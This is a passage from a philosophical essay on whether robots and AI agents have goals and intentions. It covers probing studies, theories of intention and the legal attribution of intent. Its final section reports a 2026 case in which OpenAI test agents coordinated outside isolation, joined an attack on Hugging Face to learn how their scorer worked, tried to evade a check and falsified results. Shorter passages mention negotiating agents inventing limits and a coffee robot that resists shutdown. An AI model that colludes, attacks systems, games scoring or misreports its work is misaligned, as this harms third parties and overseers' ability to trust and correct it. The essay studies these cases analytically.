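Arghal and colleagues studied a language model moving through a grid towards a goal square, and looked for plans as well as maps in its internal activity. They could predict its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time from its activity after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They predicted its first five moves correctly about 7 per cent of the time from its activity before reasoning, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the map they recovered from its activity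 had been accurate. These errors resemble the robot's trip to the empty desk, and suggest that the model was often pursuing the goal square while mistaken about where things were. Arghal and colleagues also cite Everitt and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model's goal-directedness differs measurably from its performance.

The editing results were much weaker than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal square was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they edited every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. So there is fairly good evidence that the model represents the goal's location, but still only weak evidence that this representation guides its moves.

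One result does point to something beyond the instructions. When two equally short paths led to the goal square and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs when there was a key, compared with 76 per cent when there wasn't. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the attraction is in its weights and would persist in a new conversation. Nobody told the model to collect keys, or the CoinRun agents to run past the coin, but being drawn to keys is much less than having a goal of one's own.

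Other researchers have asked agents what their goal is. *Technical Report* (2025), which evaluated goal drift in language models that have since been superseded, did this after the agents had managed an investment portfolio. In one setting, the researchers switched the agents' goal. Agents in that setting that no longer stated the assigned goal nearly always stated a mixture of it and the competing goal, such as making profits while keeping emissions low. Only GPT-4o mini ever stated the competing goal alone.

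Such statements are hard to interpret. Language models presumably learn from text in which many fund managers explain their goals, and a model can continue that kind of text whether or not the stated goal guides its trades. Schulz and Scheuber raise the same problem about studies that call language models anxious or addicted. They audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text.

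The problem also affects outcome devaluation. If we tell a language-model agent that cans are now worthless and it stops collecting them, it may only be continuing a story in which somebody learns that cans are worthless. A better test would avoid describing the change. We could use rewards to train the agent to deliver objects with a meaningless name, then let it learn in a separate task that having these objects leads to losses, and see whether it stops delivering them before any delivery has led to a loss. We could compare it with an identical copy that was never exposed to those losses, a comparison that isn't possible with rats.

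## Can a robot act for a reason or form an intention?

Some philosophers think it makes no difference whether engineers program a robot or train it, because no machine can intend anything. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, gives the argument in four lines:

1. To be an agent, a thing must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, a thing must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
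3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. Therefore, machines are not agents.

Baker treats the first premise as a definition. For the second, she relies on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that intending to do something is being disposed to think and endorse a thought like "I shall do it". Unlike a prediction, such a thought pushes the thinker towards acting. Someone can predict that she will fall asleep in a lecture without intending to. Since the thought contains "I", only something that can think of itself as "I" can have it.

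### Why "I" is not a name

Baker calls the first-person perspective irreducible because no name or description can replace "I". She imagines J. Johnson, a millionaire who loses his memory and ends up on a sheep farm. He reads about a missing millionaire called J. Johnson, so he believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's businesses have collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson isn't. Believing that he himself is wealthy therefore can't be the same as believing that J. Johnson is wealthy, although both beliefs are about him.

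Baker thinks a computer that prints sentences containing "I" gives no more evidence of thinking about itself than a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me". She argues that nobody could program a computer to think of itself as "I", because no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought "that's me". Oedipus knew that somebody had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. She adds that a person who says "I have heartburn" may be wrong about the heartburn but can't be wrong about whose it is, whereas a computer could answer every question about "I" as if it were a different computer.

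Oedipus's failure shows that nobody can work out who "I" is from facts about other people and places alone. But Baker herself says that people don't form first-person beliefs this way either, since reaching a new one seems to require already having some. So people must get their first ones in some other way, and her argument doesn't show that a machine couldn't do the same. The computer that mixes up "I" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if a person with a speech disorder swapped her pronouns, we would say the mistake was in her words rather than her thoughts.

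Baker's most testable claim is that we never need the special "he himself" to describe a machine. If a computer believes that it is in a certain state, she says, we can always replace "it" with the computer's name. She compares the computer to a self-defrosting refrigerator, for which there is no difference between defrosting itself and defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself.

But we can build a robot version of J. Johnson. Suppose an office has eight planning collectors and a network that sends every fault report to all of them. A technician has accidentally erased number 7's record of its own number. When the report "number 7 has a loose wheel" arrives, number 7 stores it and plans a route that avoids number 7, just as it would for any other broken robot. An hour later its own wheel sensor registers a wobble, and it slows down. It already had the information that number 7 had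 a loose wheel, but it slowed down only when it had the information that it itself did. Anyone who described both states in the same words would predict its behaviour wrongly.

Baker could reply that the wheel signal only slows the motors, so it isn't a thought about the robot. That may be right, but many animals also respond to the state of their own bodies without thinking "I", and it would be odd to conclude that a dog never intends to dig up a bone.

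### Berkich's reply

The philosopher Don Berkich replies to Baker in *Machine Intentions*. He doesn't claim that robots are conscious, and thinks it would be daft, at present, for a roboticist to say that there is something it is like to be her robot. Instead he rejects the second premise, using an account of intention by Donald Davidson, the philosopher who imagined Swampman. On this account, someone does A with the intention of doing B if and only if:

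1. she has a favourable attitude towards doing B;
2. she believes that by doing A she will do B;
3. this attitude and this belief cause her to do A in the right way.

For example, a person buys a ticket with the intention of seeing a film if she wants to see the film, believes that buying a ticket will let her, and buys it because of that desire and belief.

The words "in the right way" exclude flukes. Suppose the planning collector spends so long calculating how to get a can into the bin that its processor overheats, which makes its arm jerk and knock the can in. The stored goal and the facts about the can caused the result, but the robot didn't put the can in the bin intentionally. Normally, the same goal and facts produce a plan, and the plan produces the movements. This difference is fairly easy to find in a machine whose program we can read.

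Davidson's account doesn't use "I", but Baker could say that its second condition still requires a first-person belief, because the agent has to believe that she herself will do B. Berkich answers that someone can have a belief about himself without knowing that it is about him, as when J. Johnson believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but doesn't know that he is J. Johnson. Berkich thinks an agent needs only a belief that is in fact about itself, which requires it to represent itself but not to be self-conscious. He adds that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the sabre-toothed tiger" before climbing would lose time he needs to escape.

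The caveman example is weaker than it seems, because Castañeda required only a disposition to have the thought. The caveman could meet that requirement without going through the sentence first. J. Johnson also suggests that a belief that merely happens to be about oneself is not enough. If number 7 stores "number 7 can reach the desk" without linking "number 7" to its own motors, the entry won't get it to the desk. The robot needs a representation of itself that is connected to its own controls. An engineer can supply that connection, and the robot would still be well short of self-consciousness, so I think Berkich's conclusion still holds.

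However, Davidson's account allows a robot to have intentions only if it can have beliefs and favourable attitudes, and Davidson denied that even animals have beliefs. The planning collector's entry "can in bin" functions partly like a favourable attitude, because it selects what the robot does. It is much less clear whether having this entry amounts to regarding anything as good.

### The toy car and the Mars rovers

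Berkich also thinks Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He describes a wind-up toy car that came with a set of plastic disks. Each disk had notches round its edge, which moved a lever that steered the car as the disk turned. Changing the disk changed the route. Baker's argument treats every machine as a more complicated version of such a car, in which the only information is what somebody has cut into the disk.

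Many machines are different. Berkich imagines a car with an echo-locator on the front and a disk that cuts new notches in itself when there is an obstacle ahead. Another car might adjust its notches depending on whether it was getting closer to a goal. Some programs write other programs, and some develop by mutation and selection, so a person can end up with a program that does a job and not know how it works.

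Berkich's real-world example is the pair of Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told each rover where to go, and the rover mapped the ground, compared possible routes for obstacles and slopes, and chose one. Berkich calls this forming intentions of the crudest sort, but accepts that further argument would be needed to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all.

These examples answer the claim that a machine has only the information its programmer gave it. They don't answer Baker's main point that no amount of information about the world, whatever its source, gives a machine a first-person perspective. A rover that measures a slope for itself learns about the slope, but doesn't gain a first-person perspective by doing so. If a first-person perspective is necessary for intention, better sensors won't supply it, so Berkich's case depends mostly on Davidson.

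### Baker's later view

Baker later weakened her requirement. *Machine Intentions* reports that she came to distinguish a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. Baker's *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective* describes the robust kind as the ability to think of oneself as oneself, without using a name or description. The rudimentary kind requires no concept of oneself. For example, a dog that wants a bone and remembers where it buried the bone will dig there. It doesn't have to identify itself as the one who should dig, because it already perceives and acts from its own point of view.

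In 1981, Baker said that dogs can do things intentionally in a sense, but can't form the thoughts that full agency requires. She later connected the rudimentary perspective with what she called minimal agency, which infants and adult animals have. She reserved rational and moral agency for creatures that can reflect on what they do. She also came to think that being an artefact is not in itself a defect, and that the line between artefacts and natural objects is becoming harder to draw.

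The planning collector resembles the dog in several respects. It has a goal, a record of where the can is, and a plan whose steps directly control its own wheels. If these are enough to give the dog a perspective, the robot has one too. If a perspective also requires feeling something, the robot probably lacks one, and the dispute is then about consciousness rather than about the word "I". Berkich complains that Baker doesn't explain how a creature gets from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one, although children do so as they grow up.

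### Sticking to one can

People usually expect whoever has an intention to stick to it for a while, but Davidson's three conditions don't require this. *Attention as a Minimal Criterion of Intentionality in Robots* (Kopp and Gärdenfors, 2001) describes a robot, R1, that shows why this matters. R1 has an arm above a conveyor belt. One camera locates a toy brick and guides the arm towards it, and a second camera near the gripper matches the brick against stored views, each of which triggers a particular turn of the wrist. With one brick on the belt, R1 usually grasps it. If somebody moves the brick, the arm follows, and an onlooker naturally thinks that the robot is trying to pick it up.

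When there are two bricks on the belt, R1 often fails to grasp either, because it responds to one and then the other. Kopp and Gärdenfors say that it was never attending to a brick. They think Herbert, too, only looked as if it had plans and a purpose.

They propose that a robot has a minimal form of intention once it can identify the relevant objects, select one, direct its sensors at it, and keep them there. This fits Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's definition of intention, from artificial intelligence research, as choice with commitment. To track a brick as it moves or passes behind something, the robot has to represent it as the same brick.

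A robot seems to need commitment to form an intention. Keeping a camera on something can't be enough, because a security camera can follow a visitor across a car park without being committed to doing anything about her. Suppose the planning collector finds two cans at equal distances and makes a new plan every second. If small measurement errors make a different can look nearer each time, it may keep turning back and forth between them. It would do better to choose one can and keep to it until something important changed. Kopp and Gärdenfors describe a robot with roughly this balance between persistence and flexibility. It carried coloured balls to a goal, and each colour had a different value. It would keep pursuing one ball, but it could drop the ball it was carrying if a more valuable one appeared.

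### Taking something to be a reason

Sandis requires the robot to have a goal, a belief and some persistence, and also to take some consideration to count in favour of what it does. The planning collector uses the entry "can on desk" to work out its route, but this may not be the same as taking the entry to count in favour of that route.

Butterfill gives an example in which a person's belief produces an action without being a reason for it. Richard wants one of his subordinates to think well of him. He believes that she is very rich and that rich people are not impressed by favouritism, but the thought of her wealth affects him so much that he can't help favouring her. Her wealth isn't one of his reasons for favouring her, because given what he wants and believes, it counts against doing so. People usually say that in such cases the belief doesn't cause the action "in the right way". Butterfill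 thinks this phrase only renames the problem, since the right way turns out to be whatever makes the content of the belief the agent's reason.

Butterfill's purposive actions without awareness of reasons, such as running for the bus, fall between actions done for reasons and mere responses, such as reflexes, which come from associations. An action can change from one kind to another. For example, Ayesha kisses Tom to console him, and then wonders why she thought a kiss would help. She knew her purpose from the start. Her action becomes one done for a reason when she works out why a kiss should console him and goes on kissing him.

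Butterfill's evidence for the middle category comes from rats. In the version of outcome devaluation he describes, a rat works for a sugar solution by pressing a lever, and illness then puts it off the solution. The rat still presses the lever as eagerly as before, and stops only after it has encountered the solution again and avoided it. Butterfill concludes that the rat was pressing to get something it still wanted, because it hadn't yet found out that it disliked the solution. Rats presumably don't think about their reasons, so this would be purposive action without awareness of reasons.

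This version of the experiment is inconclusive. A rat pressing out of habit would also keep pressing after its illness, and the unpleasant solution that followed the next press might simply have punished the pressing. Butterfill mentions the real experiments had controls that he leaves out. The studies in which rats press less without getting any more food are better evidence for his middle category, although he doesn't rely on them.

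Butterfill argues that awareness of reasons can affect what kind of action someone performs. In Butterfill's example, Tom overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha, who is in the car, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom's action has a purpose, and it is irrational because it goes against a consideration he accepts. If awareness of reasons never affected the kind of action, Tom's would be no different in kind from that of a man who wrongly believed that Ayesha admired reckless drivers.

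Herbert's grip counts as a response. The planning collector seems to belong in the middle category, because one goal can lead it to many actions and it usually picks one that suits the situation. It has nothing like Ayesha's second thoughts.

An engineer could add something like them. Suppose that before the robot sets out, a second program deletes each entry in turn and computes the plan again. The plan fails if "can on desk" is deleted but doesn't change if "desk is brown" is. The program records that the plan depends on "can on desk", and if that entry is several hours old, it makes the robot check with its camera before driving. The robot now has an internal state that represents one thing as supporting another. This state can be wrong, and it guides what the robot does.

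I think a robot like this comes close to meeting Sandis's condition. Butterfill would probably want more. He compares the concern for acting reasonably with an honest person's concern for integrity, which is neither one goal among others nor a means to any of them. The robot's checking program exists only because it prevents wasted trips. If it began to slow deliveries, an engineer could remove it, and nothing else in the robot would give her a reason to keep it. But many people check their reasoning only when mistakes would have serious consequences, and we still say they act for reasons when they check it.

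### A definition that can be calculated

Under most of these accounts, we have to judge for ourselves whether a particular machine qualifies. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that can be applied by calculation. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed another way. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends the growth.

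The definition separates what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't light the fire. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he still would. So he intends to get the money but doesn't intend to destroy the car. (Lawyers call this direct intent.)

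In a simplified notation, let $\pi$ be the policy that the agent follows, $\hat{\pi}$ another policy that it could have followed, and $U$ how good the result is for the agent. Let $Y$ be the outcome we are asking about. The agent intends $Y$ if, for some alternative $\hat{\pi}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\bigl[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi\bigr],$$

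where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average that the agent expects. The left side is what the agent expects from doing what it does. The right side is what it would expect from doing something else if it got $Y$ regardless.

Suppose the planning collector can go or stay. It assigns a value of 5 to having the can in the bin and −1 to the trip. It predicts that the trip will be noisy but gives the noise no value either way.

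| | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 |
| Can certain to reach the bin anyway | 4 | 5 |
| Noise certain to happen anyway | 4 | 0 |

On an ordinary morning the robot goes, because going is worth 4 and staying is worth nothing. If someone promises to put the can in the bin whatever the robot does, staying is worth 5, so the robot stays. Guaranteeing that outcome changes its choice, so it intends the can to end up in the bin. If someone instead plays a recording of its motors all morning whatever it does, staying is still worth nothing and the robot still goes, so it doesn't intend the noise.

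The definition also covers the means to an end. Suppose gripping the can accounts for 0.2 of the cost and driving for 0.8. Driving the route without gripping anything would normally be worth −0.8. But if somebody guaranteed that the can would be in the robot's hand, the same drive would be worth 5 − 0.8 = 4.2, which is more than the 4 it gets when it grips the can itself. So the robot also intends to get hold of the can. Ward and colleagues' example is a coffee-fetching robot that intends to acquire beans, to work the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished.

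Agents often have more than one reason for an action, which complicates the calculation. Suppose the trip also puts a cup in the sink, worth 4, so that going is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If only the can were guaranteed, staying would be worth 5, and if only the cup were guaranteed, it would be worth 4. Both are less than 8, so on the simple definition the robot intends neither outcome. If both were guaranteed, staying would be worth 9, which is more than going. Ward and colleagues therefore let an agent intend several outcomes together, provided that no smaller set would be enough. The robot does not intend the noise, because the can and the cup are enough.

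The definition builds on one that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018, which Ward and colleagues think gives the wrong answer when luck is involved. They imagine a program that recommends videos and scores well whenever the user keeps watching. The program scores best if the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether that happens. According to Ward and colleagues, the older definition implies that the program intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep. Under their definition, an agent intends only what it believes its choice can affect.

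The calculation uses only the agent's own view of the situation. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to do it that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

### Why the definition gets no grip on Herbert

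To use the calculation on Herbert, we would need to know how good it is for Herbert to have a can at the home location, and what Herbert expects to happen if it closes its hand and if it doesn't. Herbert has no such values or expectations. Its junctions give one command priority over another without comparing their results. We could write in some values ourselves, but they would be Connell's or ones we had invented to fit Herbert's movements.

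Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour alone. If an agent changes its policy when we fix an outcome, it intended that outcome. They prove that this definition agrees with their other one for an agent that does the best thing available whichever outcome we fix, and that changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

Applied to Herbert, the behavioural version gives different answers depending on what we count as a change of policy. If the policy is the whole set of routines, Herbert intends nothing, because its routines stay the same whatever outcome we fix. If any change in movement counts, Herbert intends to have something between its fingers, because putting a can there makes the arm stop searching and go home. But a thermostat would then intend the room to be warm, because it turns off the heating if somebody else warms the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that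 the behavioural version may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. They say it is more appropriate for systems that are better described as rational agents, and Herbert is poorly described that way.

### Trying the definition on trained systems

The behavioural version is more useful for systems whose values nobody can read. Ward and colleagues apply it to the CoinRun agents, which ran on to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin in front of them. Guaranteeing the coin made no difference to what they did, so getting it wasn't what they intended, or at least wasn't a sufficient reason for their behaviour. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin.

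They also tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to get the user to say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user's message already contained the word, but continued if the message contained "apple" instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, then changed its approach once the user had said it. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say both words, with "monkey" as a means to "banana".

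In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. According to the definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, since it stopped helping once he supposedly knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have registered what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis hadn't recognised his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the original help may have been intentional.

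The results are hard to interpret because the experimenters could bring about an outcome only by adding words to the text. A sentence saying that the user already knows something may change what the model treats as true, or its goal, or it may only make some replies more likely because they usually follow such a sentence. With the planning collector, somebody can put the can in the bin without changing anything else in the room.

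More generally, Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet the assumptions of their definition. The definition assumes that a system acts on a model of causes and effects in its surroundings, and that its actions stay close to the best available when circumstances change. They also point out that an observer's model of causes and effects has to match the system's. An engineer can check this for the planning collector by reading its list of actions and their effects, but nobody has such a list for GPT-4.

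## When should people and courts attribute intentions to artificial agents?

Most people who say that a robot meant to do something have only seen or heard what it did. They haven't read its program or calculated what it expected to happen. Psychologists have studied when people talk this way. Their findings matter to the law because jurors are ordinary people and many legal rules depend on what somebody intended.

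### Jarvis and the fertilizer

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people in the United States a short story about a potato farm. An agent called Jarvis uses a new fertilizer to increase the yield, and the fertilizer pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company, or an AI robot that can make its own decisions. The versions also differ in whether Jarvis knows about the pollution, and in whether the season is dry and many people fall seriously ill, or rainy and nobody does.

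Each participant read one of the 12 versions. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, whether Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, and whether he wanted to.

Overall, ratings of wrongness, knowledge and desire did not differ significantly whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had the largest effect on ratings of wrongness and blame. In most versions, participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the person or the company. They also tended to disagree that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, even when he knew that he would. They distinguished knowing from wanting for the robot as well as for the employee, much as the formal definition of intention separates the planning collector's goal of delivering the can from the noise it makes on the way.

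Stuart and Kneer tested whether people say that a robot "knew" something only as a figure of speech. They asked participants to rate four statements side by side: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If people had been speaking figuratively, they should have preferred the cautious wordings more strongly for the robot than for the employee, but they didn't. However, half of the participants had just read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", and they may have accepted it as part of the story, as readers of a fairy tale accept that a mirror can talk. So the study is better evidence of how people judge a robot once they assume it knows something than of when they would make that assumption.

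The oddest result was that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain saved them. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people want to hold a human responsible. That is plausible, but the evidence for the difference is weak. Among participants told that the robot, Jarvis, knew about the pollution, a difference at least this large would occur almost 5 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. Among the others, the figure was almost 8 per cent.

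### Do people respond to what is inside the robot?

Stuart and Kneer also describe an experiment by de Graaf and Malle, who told people about robots and humans behaving in ways that were equally surprising, intentional and desirable. People used beliefs and desires to explain the behaviour of both robots and humans, although they mentioned needs and wants less often for robots. Banks found that people attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved alike, as long as cues such as voice and gaze matched. Yet about 60 per cent of people answered no when Banks asked directly whether a robot had a mind.

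These results suggest that people mostly go by behaviour. But they also go by things that are neither behaviour nor mechanism, such as a robot's origin and appearance. For example, Lee and colleagues found that people expected a Chinese robot to recognise landmarks in Hong Kong better than landmarks in New York. Malle and colleagues described a runaway trolley that would kill several people unless an agent diverted it towards one person. The agent was a human, a humanoid robot, a robot with wheels and arms, or an AI system in a box. People blamed the two less human-looking machines more than the human for not diverting the trolley, but blamed the humanoid about as much as the human.

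Explaining how a machine works can make people more likely, not less, to attribute a mind to it. When Shank and DeSanti included information about an AI system's algorithm, people attributed more mental states to the system and blamed it more.

None of this shows whether people respond to the internal facts that matter for intention. To find out, we could show everybody the same film of a robot fetching a can, then tell half of them that the robot stores the goal "can in bin" and the other half that it has only routines like Herbert's. If people care about the stored goal, the first group should be readier to say that the robot meant to put the can in the bin. If both groups said so equally often, they would be relying on behaviour alone. Dennett might not call that a mistake if they could still predict what the robot would do next.

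### Intent as a legal tool

Courts have to decide cases even though philosophers disagree about minds. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that this is less of a problem than it seems, because the law has never treated intent as simply a fact about someone's mind.

In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had led the buyer to reasonably believe he was serious. Criminal courts convict corporations, which have no minds, by treating what employees knew or intended as the corporation's own knowledge or intent. In tort law, someone can count as intending a harm that he knew was substantially certain, even if he didn't want it.

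Gervais and Nay therefore ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular legal rule. It could for a contract but not for a crime. They think Searle's distinction between derived and original intentionality matters little here, since the law has never required intent to be original. A court could treat the planning collector's deliveries as intentional without deciding whether "can in bin" is the robot's own goal.

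They propose that courts consider five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is.

A system with no goal could still be opaque and work in a risky place, and people could still trust it. If the laboratory lent Herbert to a nursery school, the threshold for treating its grip as intentional would drop, although nothing in Herbert would have changed. This makes sense if "intentional" means only that somebody should answer for the grip as if they had meant it, but then we would learn little about the robot from a court's finding of intent.

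Gervais and Nay ran two experiments on initiative and persistence, which concern what the system itself does. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a small web server despite missing software, blocked permissions and other faults. It often changed its approach but never replaced the task with a different one, even when it gave up. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents made up budget limits that nobody had given them.

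The server experiment, like the trials in which we moved the bin and blocked the doorway, is some evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal. But the goal came directly from the instructions, like the setting on the planning collector's dial. The results also need an independent check, because an AI coding tool, Claude Code, built the experiments, ran them and made the preliminary evaluation with little human guidance.

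Gervais and Nay don't want courts to find machines guilty of crimes. They say that an AI system can't be punished, deterred or shamed, and that its conduct should count as the conduct of the people or companies behind it. In a criminal case, they would usually ask whether those people were reckless, meaning they knew about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway.

The comparison with corporations is weaker when no person intended what the AI agent did. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have for two thousand years acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. When a court says that a company intended to defraud its customers, it can usually point to somebody in the company who did. But an AI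 agent may deceive a customer when nobody in the company intended it. There may still be good reason to make the company pay, but the court would have no person's intention to attribute to the company.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do. They worry that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by having a program act for them. They propose holding the people who make and use the programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care. These standards compare what people did with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever they themselves had in mind.

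Ayres and Balkin argue that the law doesn't judge everyone this way because looking at people's actual states of mind helps protect their liberty. In American law, for instance, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Under a stricter rule, people might keep quiet about things that are true and important. A program has no such liberty to protect. A strict rule could discourage its makers from building useful programs, but Ayres and Balkin think a standard of reasonable care is flexible enough to avoid this.

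Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and the model invents some. Ayres and Balkin say we should compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its makers took reasonable care in choosing the training material, testing the model and filtering its output. A user who publishes the list without checking it can also be liable.

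The two proposals overlap more than their titles suggest. Gervais and Nay also place responsibility on people, and Ayres and Balkin also let the law attribute intentions to programs where necessary, by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The law would then presume that the planning collector intends the noise of its trip as well as the delivery of the can. This would be a serious mistake as an account of intention, but it may do no harm as a legal presumption, because its purpose is to decide which people are liable.

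The designer's choice of mechanism matters under both proposals, but in different ways. Suppose Herbert's hand bruises a visitor's wrist. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, a court would judge the design. Connell knew that the hand would close on anything that broke the beam, so the court would ask whether a reasonable designer would have made the grip weaker. It would ask the same about the planning collector, and it wouldn't matter that only the collector stores a goal.

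Gervais and Nay argue that a deliberate design choice can also stand in for an intention to cause harm. If a company builds a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot does this by exploiting their loneliness, the law may treat that influence as intentional. They discuss a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. The claim was that the company had designed a product whose foreseeable behaviour endangered young users, not that the chatbot intended any harm. Early in the case, the court refused to treat it as only a dispute about free speech.

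Training makes the designer's part harder to describe. The engineer who trained the learning collector never chose the connection between its beam and its hand, so she might say that she couldn't have foreseen what it would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that we would put responsibility in the wrong place if we accepted developers' claims that a harm was unforeseeable because the exact chain of causes was new or obscure. That seems right to me. Someone who parks a lorry on a hill without the brake on can be at fault without foreseeing which wall it will hit. The engineer still chose the reward, the tests and the building in which to release the robot, so the fact that it learned its grip doesn't excuse her much.

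### A score for intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how far a system behaves like something with intentions. Their Functional Intentionality Test rates a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions: purpose ($P$), foresight ($F$), volition ($V$, meaning action that the system starts by itself), temporal commitment ($T$, persistence over time) and coherence ($C$). The overall score is the average:

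$$\text{FIT}=\frac{P+F+V+T+C}{5}$$

The score determines the system's level, from 0 to 4. Level 3 starts at a score of 3.0, and level 4 at 3.6. People are meant to supervise systems more closely at higher levels, and designers can lower a system's level by limiting its memory, planning or freedom to start new tasks. Chiappetta and Mahari think designers shouldn't build systems at the highest levels by default.

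They describe the test as a proposal that still needs validation. Their one worked example is an imaginary system that drafts contracts. They place it at about 3.0 but don't give its ratings on the separate dimensions. We also don't know yet whether two people rating the same system would agree.

The formula also has problems that can be found without an experiment. Suppose a system gets 4 on every dimension except foresight, where it gets 0. Its score is 16/5 = 3.2, so it reaches level 3 although it anticipates none of the consequences of its actions. It is hard to see which outcomes such a system could intend. Persistence is also easy to misjudge. An evaluator who only counted attempts might rate Herbert as highly committed when it was stuck in one of its endless loops.

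A more basic limitation is that the score describes a whole system. The planning collector would get a single number, even though it intends the can to reach the bin and doesn't intend the noise. A court usually wants to know whether somebody intended a particular outcome, and an average can't show that. A single number might still help a company decide how closely to supervise a robot, which is the main use Chiappetta and Mahari have in mind.

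### A motive that no designer had

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was not part of their assigned tasks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributes a motive to the agents in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. Many of the agents had tasks that an unintended flaw in the test made impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

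Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack, in their written reasoning, was to learn how the scorer worked. Other reasons included getting solutions to their own tasks and gaining access that the whole group could use.

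These written reasons would be weak evidence by themselves, like the goals stated by the agents that managed investments, but these agents' situation and behaviour support them. Many were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so stealing solutions would have been little use to them, while information about the scorer might have helped.

The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their results, and they worked hard to get around this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never included one. As with the robot that drove to an empty desk, we can explain this work only by mentioning what the agents believed, since nothing in the real scorer made it necessary. And presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted them to spend days on it.

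We could test the motive further by giving new agents a full description of the scorer and seeing whether they still joined an attack. METR couldn't do this because it had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI used only internally. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable. At least 96 of the transcripts contained results that agents had falsified, although the falsifications METR noticed were small and obvious tests. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

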